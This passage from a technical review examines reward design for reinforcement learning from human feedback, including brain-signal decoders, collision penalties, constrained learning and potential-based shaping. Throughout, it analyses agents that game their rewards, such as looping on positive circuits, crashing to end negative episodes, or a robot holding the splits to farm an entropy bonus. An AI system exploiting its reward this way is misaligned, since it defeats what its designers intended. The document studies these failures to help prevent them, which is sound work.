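The loitering problem can arise in practice because human trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined the feedback of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, using one key for reward and another for punishment. Over the whole session, 45 of them gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave more reward than punishment.

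An agent trained on such feedback can often find a *positive circuit*, a loop of behaviour that returns it to its starting state with a net gain in reward. If the loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, repeating it forever gives a discounted return of about 50. The trainer may be unable to make reaching the goal worth that much.

Knox and Stone tested this on the car task. They used models of 19 trainers' feedback as the reward for new agents and varied the discount factor γ. An episode ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, agents trained on 18 of the 19 models got the worst possible score, and at γ = 1 all of them did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, where it considered only the next reward. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each was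 moving in a loop.

The trainers had originally taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and they may have adapted their feedback to those agents. In a further experiment, people therefore trained a simulated robot live, at one of five discount factors, to find water in a maze-like grid of 30 cells. Success fell as the discount factor rose. After training, the reward models of 35 of the 42 people contained at least one positive circuit. The other seven people had all given less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment.

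These findings explain why most earlier systems that learned from human reward used low discount factors. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, suspected that γ = 0 would generally work best in episodic tasks. The later work made the task continuous. When the robot reached the water, the software moved it back to the start and the agent counted rewards from the next attempt as part of the same future, so reaching the goal no longer cut off reward. Agents trained at γ = 0.99 then did about as well as those trained at lower values, and they learned more about the goal. With the usual route blocked, 9 of the 19 agents successfully trained at γ = 0.99 still reached the water within 100 steps, compared with none of those trained at γ = 0 or 0.7.

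Making all human reward negative would also eliminate positive circuits, but Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every possible ending is good. They added a pit closer to the start than the water was. In the episodic version, the best plan for an agent that receives only punishment is probably to fall into the pit every time, much like the arm that crashes to avoid further penalties. People trained agents far less successfully in this version than in the one without episodes. A second agent, which was worse at maximising its reward, did better than the first in the episodic version. Knox and Stone suspect this was because it was less likely to find the positive circuits.

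Their results only partly apply to the composite reward. The key presses were deliberate, and they were the agent's only reward, so no separate success reward could outweigh the reward from repeating a loop. An ErrP decoder also doesn't give positive feedback just to encourage a struggling learner. Its bias comes from the rule for r_h and from the typical value of p, both of which a designer can check before training.

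One result suggests that a positive constant can slow exploration even in a task without endings. The weaker agent mostly updated its estimates for cells near its current position. In the version without endings, it took 272 steps on average to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every cell. Knox and Stone suspect that positive reward made familiar cells look better than unvisited ones, whose values were still zero. Soft actor-critic also learns only from states it has visited, so the rule 1 − p could slow exploration in fixed-length episodes, although it doesn't change the best policy. Neither arm experiment compared 1 − p with 0.5 − p on the same task.

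### Reward scale and the entropy bonus

The human term interacts with soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness through the size of reward differences and through the ending of episodes.

Soft actor-critic moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. Only differences in Q-value between actions affect these probabilities, because a constant added to every action's Q-value cancels out. Suppose the arm has two movements that lead to the same place and differ only in the decoder's response, p = 0.2 for one and p = 0.7 for the other. Their Q-values differ by 0.5α. With τ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the agent picks the movement with the higher Q-value 56 per cent of the time. With α = 0.7, it does so 85 per cent of the time. A larger α therefore makes the agent follow the decoder more closely and act less randomly.

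*Soft Actor-Critic* reports that, on a simulated four-legged robot, rewards that were too small left the policy almost uniformly random, so it failed to exploit what it had learned. When rewards were too large, the policy improved quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution. In an experiment that compares several values of the weight α at a fixed temperature, agents with a higher weight may therefore do better because the human signal is useful, or because the temperature was too high for the smaller rewards.

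Haarnoja and colleagues' automatic tuning largely separates these effects. It adjusts the temperature until the policy's average entropy matches a target, so a larger reward doesn't make the agent less random overall. *Bridging the Gap* reports that this tuning improved stability and final performance.

The agent collects the entropy bonus at every step until the episode ends, so the bonus can also reward the agent for prolonging the episode. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this on a chain of five positions. The agent started at the left end and lost 0.05 a step until it reached the right end, which ended the episode. With a temperature of 0.2, a fully random policy earned a bonus of about 0.14 a step, for a net gain of 0.09. Agents with that fixed temperature hardly ever learned to finish. With automatic temperature tuning, all the agents eventually learned to finish, but more slowly than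 agents without the bonus in their Q-values.

A two-legged robot that had to walk across rough ground behaved similarly. It lost 100 points if it fell, which ended the episode. Partway through training, it learned to do the splits and stay there, collecting the bonus until the episode reached its limit of 1,600 steps. The bonus soon shrank as the temperature dropped, but the robot took a long time to stop doing the splits.

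For an arm, the bonus can be far larger than the human term. Yu and colleagues note that the official implementation starts with a temperature of 1. If the arm has seven action dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1, a fully random policy has an entropy of 7 × log 2, or 4.85. The bonus per step is then also 4.85, about 60 times the 0.08 from the decoder in the earlier example. The entropy of a continuous action can also be negative once the policy becomes precise. With a target entropy of −1 per dimension and a temperature that has fallen to 0.02, the bonus is −0.14 a step, and adding the human term gives −0.06. The same agent could thus gain from prolonging episodes early in training and from cutting them short later.

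A positive bonus also penalizes a fatal collision more heavily than the designer intended. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) points out that an agent whose episode ends on failure loses all the entropy bonus it could still have collected, and this loss acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature.

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. One subtracts a running average from the bonus, so that it is zero on average. The other removes the bonus from the Q-values and keeps it only in the policy update. Both solved the chain task, and removing the bonus from the Q-values usually worked at least as well. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) does something similar to the first, shifting its entropy reward so that it is zero at the intended level of exploration. Subtracting a running average could also work for the human term, since Yu and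 colleagues observe that any reward an agent generates for itself can distort episodes in this way. But the average would have to come from recent behaviour, and it would drift as the robot improved.

Their tests on simulated robot arms suggest that relying on fixed-length episodes alone is risky. Standard soft actor-critic did much worse on two of the four tasks than the version without the bonus in its Q-values. Reaching the goal did not end the episode in tasks such as pushing a box, so a constant bonus should have made no difference. One likely reason for the gap is that the bonus kept changing as the temperature fell, so the Q-values had to keep adjusting. The human term also changes over training, as the arm makes fewer errors and the average p falls.

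### What the two experiments leave unstated

Both papers omit most of the numbers needed to tell whether the arm in either experiment had a reason to loiter or crash. Neither paper gives the discount factor or the sizes of the success reward and collision penalty, and neither states whether success or a collision ends an episode. Both cite the original version of soft actor-critic, which needs a hand-chosen reward scale, but neither gives the temperature or mentions automatic tuning.

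Kim and colleagues' 150 episodes add up to their total of 150,000 steps only if every episode ran its full length, which suggests that success did not end the episode. If so, the 0.5 difference between the two rules did not affect which policy was best in the can task, and the arm gained nothing by delaying delivery to prolong the episode. It is still unclear whether the arm received the success reward once or at every step while the can stayed in place. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if the arm receives it once and nearly 100 if it receives it at each of the remaining 500 steps. The human term at α = 0.1 can add at most 10 to the return, so it could dominate a one-time success reward but hardly matter next to a repeated one.

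The November paper gives no episode length. The average number of collisions was between 1.9 and 3.7, depending on the condition. If these are counts per episode, a collision cannot have ended the episode, so the arm could not have escaped a negative human term by crashing. It is unknown whether success ended the episode. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* attributes the low success rate at the highest weight to amplified decoder noise, but if success did end the episode, an arm that had learned to loiter would produce the same result. A loitering arm would often bring the object close to the goal and then fail to finish, while an arm misled by noise would fail all over the table.

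## Collision penalties, and collisions as a constraint

A simulator can detect contact without a decoder, but the designer of a collision penalty still has to decide which contacts count, how hard they must be and how often to penalize them. Each choice can change the total penalty by a factor of ten or more.

### What counts as a collision

Both arm experiments ran in robosuite, a software package for simulating robot arms. It has a function that checks whether any body in one group is touching any body in another. The function applies no force threshold, so brushing the bottle counts the same as knocking it over. If the designer names only one group, the function counts contact with anything, including the can the gripper is supposed to grasp. Kim and colleagues penalised only contacts between the gripper and the obstacles. Taken literally, that rule means there is no penalty when the forearm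 hits the bottle, or when the can hits it while in the gripper.

Force thresholds vary widely. *WAtcher* (2026), which trains a model to reject unsafe arm movements, ignores intended grasps and counts any other contact that averages more than 1.25 newtons, about the weight of a small apple, over a 4-millisecond simulation step. For its test questions, it uses a coarser threshold, which a contact lasting a tenth of a second must average 10 newtons to reach. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) derives a limit for each task from the peak forces in 50 expert demonstrations and never sets it below 50 newtons. A knock of 20 newtons lasting a tenth of a second would exceed both of *WAtcher*'s thresholds but not *BOKBO*'s.

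A graded penalty avoids treating a touch and a blow alike. *FORGE* (2024), which trains robots to fit parts together, charges for the force F above a threshold F_th:

penalty = β × max(0, F − F_th)

where β sets the cost of each extra newton. The robot receives the threshold as an input, so the user can lower it for fragile parts without retraining.

The total penalty also depends on whether the designer applies it once per collision or at every step of contact. At robosuite's default rate of 20 actions a second, half a second of contact with the bottle results in ten penalties instead of one. The collision sensor in the driving simulator CARLA produces one event per collision per frame (CARLA, *Sensors reference*), so a car scraping along a wall can trigger a long series of events. *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), a simulator for unmanned boats, subtracts 0.25 points at each step of contact. A boat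 that never pulls away loses 375 points over the episode, while reaching a waypoint earns 3. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty at the moment of impact would be only about 25 points, which is still about eight times the reward for the waypoint.

Penalizing the robot at every step of a collision gives it a reason to back away, whereas a single penalty lets it keep pushing with no further penalty. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for robot arms, records the number of violations separately from the time spent in violation, so one long contact doesn't look like many short ones.

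Even the simulator's report of contact can be wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) investigated 99 cases in which a can placed in a basket shot away. The physics engine, PhysX, had reported that the can and basket overlapped by a median of 21.5 millimetres. In the 35 episodes the researchers traced, the parts reported as overlapping were a median of 15 millimetres apart. A fixed numerical threshold in the software caused the error. The two arm experiments used a different engine, MuJoCo, but any penalty based on reported contact depends on the engine computing the geometry correctly.

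### Whether a collision ends the episode

A collision that ends the episode also cuts off later reward, which can encourage crashing if that reward is mostly negative. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained an arm to reach a goal among pillars. In early runs where collisions ended the episode, the arm ended up colliding in every episode unless the researchers added a reward term for keeping clear of the pillars. The reward subtracted the distance to the goal at every step, so crashing may have been the quickest way to stop losing reward. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

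In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise with simulated mobile robots trained by soft actor-critic. The robot gained 10 points for success and lost 10 for a collision. After a first collision, it continued from where it was, and the scene reset only after a second. In tests where any collision counted as a failure, the average success rate across ten training runs rose from 93 to 96 per cent in the training environment and from 74 to 80 per cent in an unfamiliar one.

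The critic in this method still treats each collision as the end of the episode, with no value beyond the penalty. That suits a robot that earns reward for progress, but it would preserve the incentive to crash for an arm whose human feedback term is usually negative.

### Why a penalty can stop learning

Suppose an arm has γ = 0.99 and a success reward of 1. A short path takes 100 steps, with a 10 per cent chance of a collision at step 50. A longer path around the bottle takes 150 steps and is safe. A collision costs P once, and the episode continues. The expected returns are:

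short path: 0.99⁹⁹ − 0.1 × 0.99⁴⁹ × P = 0.370 − 0.061P

long path: 0.99¹⁴⁹ = 0.224

The trained arm takes the long path once the collision penalty P exceeds about 2.4. A penalty equal to the success reward would not be enough, because the detour delays success by 50 steps and the collision is unlikely. If a collision also ended the episode, the arm would lose the success reward too, so a penalty of about 1.8 would be enough.

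An untrained arm faces a different choice. Suppose it succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts, at step 100, and collides in 50 per cent of them, at step 50:

trying: 0.02 × 0.370 − 0.5 × 0.611 × P = 0.0074 − 0.306P

staying still: 0

For an untrained arm, staying still is better than trying once P exceeds about 0.024, a hundredth of the 2.4 needed to make the trained arm take the detour. At P = 2.4, trying is better than staying still only if the arm succeeds about four times as often as it collides, and it can't get that good without moving. Soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness keeps the arm moving for a while, but unless the arm improves in time, the Q-values will shift its policy towards staying still.

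Experiments have found both sides of this trade-off. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) trained simulated pedestrians and found that they reached their destinations less reliably when the collision penalty was above or below about 0.05. In *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), agents had to pass one another in a narrow hallway. With a high penalty, they never entered, because the wide zone they avoided around every obstacle covered the hallway. They collided on purpose when the penalty was low, because they lost more reward by waiting for others to pass. A modest penalty can still be useful. In *The One RING* (2024), which trains one navigation policy for many robot bodies, a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77 to 4.03 per cent.

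A dense human term can help the untrained arm because it distinguishes good movements from bad ones before the arm has succeeded. Suppose the decoder gives p = 0.3 when the arm moves towards the can, 0.7 when it moves away and 0.5 when it stays still. With r_h = 0.5 − p and α = 0.3, the human term adds 0.06 for a good movement, −0.06 for a bad one and 0 for staying still. Random movement still gains nothing on average, but the arm can learn from individual steps which movements to repeat. A hundred good movements give a return of about 3.8. Even if the arm still collides half the time, collisions at P = 2.4 reduce the expected return by only 0.73, so moving is now better than staying still.

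This works only if the decoder responds to what the arm does. A stream of reward worth 3.8 also exceeds the success reward, so once the arm has learned to reach the goal, it may start to delay finishing in order to collect more reward.

A low collision count can also mean that the arm rarely completes its task. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, the highest feedback weight gave both the fewest collisions, 1.86 on average, and the lowest success rate, 0.14.

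### Limiting collisions instead of pricing them

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer chooses an acceptable number of collisions instead of a price for each one:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the policy's expected return without the collision penalty, J_C is its expected number of collisions per episode, and d is the limit. The usual method still charges for collisions, but it learns the price during training. This price is the Lagrange multiplier λ. The agent maximises

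J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and after each batch of episodes the software updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. λ rises when collisions exceed the limit and falls when they are below it, but it never drops below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

A limit such as "no more than one collision in 20 episodes" is easier to choose than a penalty, and it means the same thing in every task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed values of λ in five simulated tasks. The largest value that kept the return above 75 per cent of its unpenalised level was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. A limit would also suit the composite reward, because raising α makes a fixed collision penalty smaller relative to the human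 term, whereas a multiplier learned to enforce the limit can rise to compensate.

With this update, the untrained arm can get stuck alternating between moving and staying still. With d = 0.1, η = 0.5 and λ starting at zero, a collision rate of 0.5 per episode raises λ to 0.2 in one update. That is well above 0.024, so the arm does better by staying still. If it stops moving, its collisions fall to zero and λ drops by 0.05 per update, reaching zero after four. The arm then starts moving again, colliding as often as before, and the cycle repeats. Staying still satisfies the constraint, so the constraint does not help the arm explore.

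A trained arm can also switch back and forth between paths. Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per episode, and the best policy takes the short path half the time and the long path the other half. If the penalty λ is applied at the moment of collision, the short path always has the higher return when λ is below 2.4, and the long path always does when λ is above it. So λ keeps crossing 2.4, and the arm keeps switching. Because a real policy takes time to respond, λ continues to rise after it is high enough, and the arm becomes too cautious before λ comes down.

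*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes this overshooting and oscillation as inherent to the method. The basic rule sums past violations. The paper adds two terms, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing, which make λ respond sooner and oscillate less. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) found that the running total can still grow too quickly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe, as the untrained arm's is. It replaced the total with a weighted average. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces oscillation further by estimating disturbances and compensating for them, but tests this only in simulation.

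The starting value of λ also matters. In *CSPO* (2026), a standard constrained learner often became overly cautious when λ started high, and could exceed the limit for long periods when λ started low. Using a separate multiplier for each state could in principle make the arm careful only near the bottle. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that learning these multipliers with a neural network worsens the oscillation and can wrongly penalise safe areas near a hazard.

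Tuning the multiplier can't fix a poor definition of collision. If J_C counts only the gripper's contacts, the arm can meet the limit and still hit things with its elbow. A limit on the average also permits an occasional violent collision, and it doesn't count a near miss that makes the person at the table flinch. The human term could discourage near misses while the constraint limits contact.

### Predicted brain responses in a driving simulator

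In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared a reward based on brain responses with a constrained learner and several other methods. They recorded EEG from 32 people driving in virtual reality in CARLA, but kept the data from only 20 because the other 12 had motion sickness or didn't engage enough with the task.

In the left-turn task, the driver had to cross a stream of cars that would not give way. In the emergency-braking task, the driver followed a car that braked without warning, with another car close behind. Zhuang and colleagues measured the *P3*, a positive peak in brain activity 300 to 500 milliseconds after the lead car braked. The peak was much larger when people had to brake themselves than when software braked for them. People with a later peak tended to brake later, although the correlation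 was only just significant (p = 0.044).

A P3 is not an ErrP, because it follows unexpected or important events whether or not anyone has made a mistake. A driver who brakes perfectly can still produce a strong P3 when the car ahead stops. Zhuang and colleagues write that their work "leverages ErrP", but they measured a reaction to a demanding situation rather than a judgement of how well anyone was driving.

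While the driving agent learned, a small neural network predicted from three successive images of the road whether the scene would cause a strong response in a driver, so no one wore electrodes at this stage. Zhuang and colleagues defined "strong" with a threshold that divided the training data into equal halves, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The network was right 82 per cent of the time on average over five test splits. These splits were random, according to the supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, so the same driver's data could appear in both training and test sets, and the result doesn't show how well the network would predict a new driver's responses. A version given only one image reached 80 per cent, which suggests that the three-image network relied mainly on how the scene looked at one moment, perhaps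 on how close the next car was.

The agent's reward at each step had four parts:

- the network's predicted probability of a strong response, multiplied by −1
- −100 for a collision
- −1 for idling, meaning a speed below 0.2 metres per second
- a term for following distance, based on the time the car would need to cover the gap to the car ahead

In the notation of the composite reward, r_h is minus the predicted probability, α is 1, and the other terms make up r_env. The idling and following-distance terms had their own weights. Before weighting, the distance term added between 1 and 2 points for a gap of one to two seconds and subtracted up to 10 for gaps outside that range. The human term could subtract at most 1 point per step. With the study's γ of 0.95, losing 1 point at every step forever gives a discounted total of −20, a fifth of the collision penalty, so the human term could influence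 how the car drove but could hardly make a crash worthwhile.

The distance term also discouraged the car from stopping. A stationary car would never close the gap, so it would lose the full 10 points at every step, for a long-run total of −200 before weighting. With a weight of 1 on that term, the penalty for stopping permanently would be twice the penalty for a collision.

Zhuang and colleagues trained five models per method from different random starting points and tested them in a different simulated town. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 once for each collision.

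| Method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |
| Preference feedback | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Policy initialised from human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Human guidance added to the replay buffer | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Constrained learner | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |

For the preference baseline, three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, which took about ten hours. The brain-based reward scored higher in both tasks, but the spreads are wide. If these spreads are standard deviations across the five models, the 13-point lead over preference feedback in braking has a standard error of about 22 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The lead over plain reinforcement learning is 63 points in braking, nearly four times its standard error, but only 12 points in left turns,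 with a standard error of about 10.

Zhuang and colleagues report route completion of 85 ± 43 for their method in braking, but five scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 85 can have a standard deviation of at most about 34. The 43 is therefore either an error or a different measure of spread, which makes the other spreads harder to interpret.

All the agents still collided often. The average collision factor in braking was 0.84 for the brain-based reward, 0.80 for preference feedback, 0.72 for the constrained learner and 0.66 for the plain one. If each run ended at its first collision, those averages correspond to collisions in 40, 50, 70 and 85 per cent of runs, respectively. Zhuang and colleagues don't report the constrained learner's collision limit or the step size of its multiplier, so its poor score may reflect those settings as much as the method.

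The study also doesn't establish that the brain recordings were needed. The network may have learned to recognise dangerous scenes, such as those with a car close ahead, and penalising those scenes would help an agent avoid crashes however they were labelled. A network trained on a simple physical measure, such as the time left before a collision, would have been a useful comparison. Without that comparison, the braking result is good evidence that a dense warning signal helps, but weaker evidence that the signal has to come from a person's brain.

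## When an added reward changes the best policy

A designer may add a human term only to help the arm learn faster, but the addition can change which behaviour earns the most. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of positions. Each move has a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1. Without discounting, the agent can earn more by going back and forth for ever than by finishing.

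### Added rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the can is to its place. For each move from s to s′, the agent then receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's reward. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns something, and moving back takes it away again. Adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

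To see why, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later step. Only the two ends of the sum remain:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) depends only on where the episode starts, so it is the same for every policy. If the task never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero. In both cases, every policy's return changes by −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every action's Q-value in state s, which leaves soft actor-critic's action probabilities unchanged.

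A three-state version of the can task shows the cancellation. The arm is at the start, above the can's place, or finished, and these states have potentials of 0, 1 and 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the reward for success is 1.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to above the place | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Above the place back to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Hovering above the place | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
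| Above the place to finished | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

Direct delivery returns 0.9 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0.9, the same as without shaping. Going back and forth returns 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 per round, and hovering forever also returns 0. If the arm instead received a plain bonus of 0.9 each time it arrived above the place, going back and forth forever would return 4.7, compared with 1.8 for delivering the can.

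Potential-based rewards can change the best policy if final states have nonzero potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two endings. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0, the agent earns 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the ending with no task reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero removes the problem. Grześ applies the same rule to episodes that run out of time. However, if the agent still counts the estimated value of the state it stopped in, that state can keep its usual potential, because the estimate already includes a matching −Φ(s_N).

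The same condition explains why a constant reward can make the arm delay finishing. At γ = 0.99, shaping would add 0.08 per step if every state before the end had a potential of −8. It would also add 8 on the final step, when the potential rises from −8 to 0. A constant reward of 0.08 per step leaves out that final reward, so the arm gives up about 8 by finishing.

### What the theorem leaves open

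Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward, apart from rescaling the task's own reward, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Other forms may still leave it unchanged in a particular environment.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. For a simple agent that keeps its Q-values in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting each Q-value at Φ(s), according to Bahrpeyma's review of the theory in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, which is what the agent is trying to learn. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found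 only marginal gains in learning speed with a simulated humanoid robot, though the potential-based rewards were less sensitive to scaling than ordinary ones.

Potentials can also change during training. The intermediate terms in the sum still cancel if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent visited it, so that the added reward at step t is γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potentials while the agent learns.

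### Why the human term can change the best policy

Potential-based rewards add up to the same total for any two routes that start and end in the same states and take the same number of steps. An observer's reactions can add up to different totals for such routes because they also depend on how the arm moved.

Suppose the arm in the three-state example can reach the position above the can's place by passing close to the bottle or by going around it. The task reward subtracts 0.05 for going around, because that movement uses more energy. The decoder gives p = 0.7 for the close pass and p = 0.2 for the wide one. Both movements end in the same state, so any potential would reward them equally. The human term 0.5 − p favours the wide one by 0.5α, which outweighs the energy cost once α is above 0.1. With α = 0.3, and leaving out the reaction to the delivery itself, the returns are:

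close pass: −0.06 + 0.9 = 0.84

wide pass: 0.09 − 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.94

This change is harmful if the task reward already includes everything the person wants, because the human term then makes the arm waste energy. If the person wants clearance and the task reward omits it, the human term is there to produce this change. Low potentials near the bottle wouldn't have the same effect, since the arm would lose reward on entering the area and regain roughly the same amount on leaving. A method that guarantees the best policy won't change therefore prevents the arm from learning a preference missing from the task reward.

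Human reward can change the best policy even when it is given only once per episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which trajectory is best.

### Attempts to make any advice harmless

When the task reward is complete, a designer may want human advice to speed up learning without putting the final policy at risk. People usually find it easier to judge actions than to assign potentials to states. So Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to convert advice about actions into potentials automatically in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*.

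Their potential depends on the action as well as the state. The agent learns it alongside the ordinary Q-function, using the negative of the advice as the reward. If r_adv is the advice, the learned potential satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −r_adv(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = r_adv(s, a), so the agent receives the advice as a difference between potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The advice rewarded every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly found a loop that earned reward, and it got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. The agent with the converted advice learned faster than one with no advice.

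A potential that depends on the action shifts the Q-values of different actions by different amounts. To recover the best policy for the task, the agent has to add the potential back when it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that it should add the potential's initial value, so it needs no correction if the potential starts at zero.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The initial value is the right correction only for the agent's first action. At any later time t, the cancelling sum starts from the current potential Φ_t, so the agent has to add Φ_t instead. The problem also follows from the method's equations. Once the potential has settled, the added reward equals the advice on average, so the agent has the same incentives as if it had received the advice directly.

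A test on a grid of four cells, with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal, confirmed the flaw. Agents using the original method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration, while agents that added Φ_t did. But when the advice was good, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes the potential increasingly negative, so the agent's current correction is larger than the reward it received earlier and discourages the recommended moves.

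The repair that Behboudian and colleagues proposed, policy invariant explicit shaping, keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. After that, the advice has no direct influence, and the agent can learn the best policy for the task even if the advice was bad. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on the large grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, the researchers matched the fade to the quality of the advice. On the four-cell grid, the influence lasted 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Someone training a real robot may not know in advance which kind they have.

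Bahrpeyma reviews a newer method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping, which uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the added reward so that the task's best actions stay best. It preserved the benefit of exploration bonuses on a difficult Atari game where earlier corrections had not helped. None of these methods would suit someone who wants the arm to keep its distance from the bottle after training, because each is designed to restore the policy that the task reward alone would produce.

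### A reward learned from watched games

Xu and colleagues reduced how much people had to watch by collecting all the human feedback before training. Their earlier approach, called full access, used a viewer's reaction to every move during training and subtracted a penalty whenever the decoder detected an ErrP. The newer method has four steps.

1. A search program generates 10 or 20 complete maze games, balancing good moves against visits to unfamiliar cells.
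2. A person watches the games while wearing electrodes, and the decoder labels each move as correct or wrong.
3. A neural network learns a Q-function, Q_h, that describes a player who would usually choose the moves labelled correct.
4. A formula converts Q_h into an extra reward for the agent.

The third step has to tolerate wrong labels, since the decoder misclassified more than a quarter of the moves on average. The method therefore assumes that the imagined player chooses randomly but favours better moves:

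π_h(a|s) = exp((Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s))/τ)

Here V_h(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and τ is a temperature, as in soft actor-critic. If one of four moves has a Q-value of 2, the others have 0 and τ = 1, the player chooses the best move 71 per cent of the time. Training makes moves labelled correct more likely and moves labelled wrong less likely. Xu and colleagues describe this as maximising likelihood, but their printed formula adds up the probabilities instead of their logarithms. That would limit the effect of a wrong label, because a single probability can't change the total by more than 1, whereas a logarithm can fall without limit.

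The labels only show which moves are better within a cell. Raising all four Q-values in one cell by the same amount leaves the player's choices unchanged, so the network can't tell how the values of different cells should compare. For this reason, the method adds a correction t(s) for each state. The extra reward is

r_h = Q_h(s, a) + t(s) − γ max[Q_h(s′, a′) + t(s′)]

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Xu and colleagues chose t to keep these rewards small across the watched moves and a set of random moves that nobody had labelled.

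The formula looks as though it could change the best policy in many ways, but most of it cancels out. Let M(s) be the highest value of Q_h in state s, and define Φ(s) = −(M(s) + t(s)). Adding and subtracting M(s) gives

r_h = [Q_h(s, a) − M(s)] + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

The second bracket, the only one containing the correction t, is potential-based shaping. It can speed up or slow down learning, but it can't change the best policy if the final state's potential is zero, a condition Xu and colleagues don't mention. Under that condition, only the first bracket can change the best policy. It is the imagined player's *advantage function*, which is zero for the top-rated move in each state and negative for every other move.

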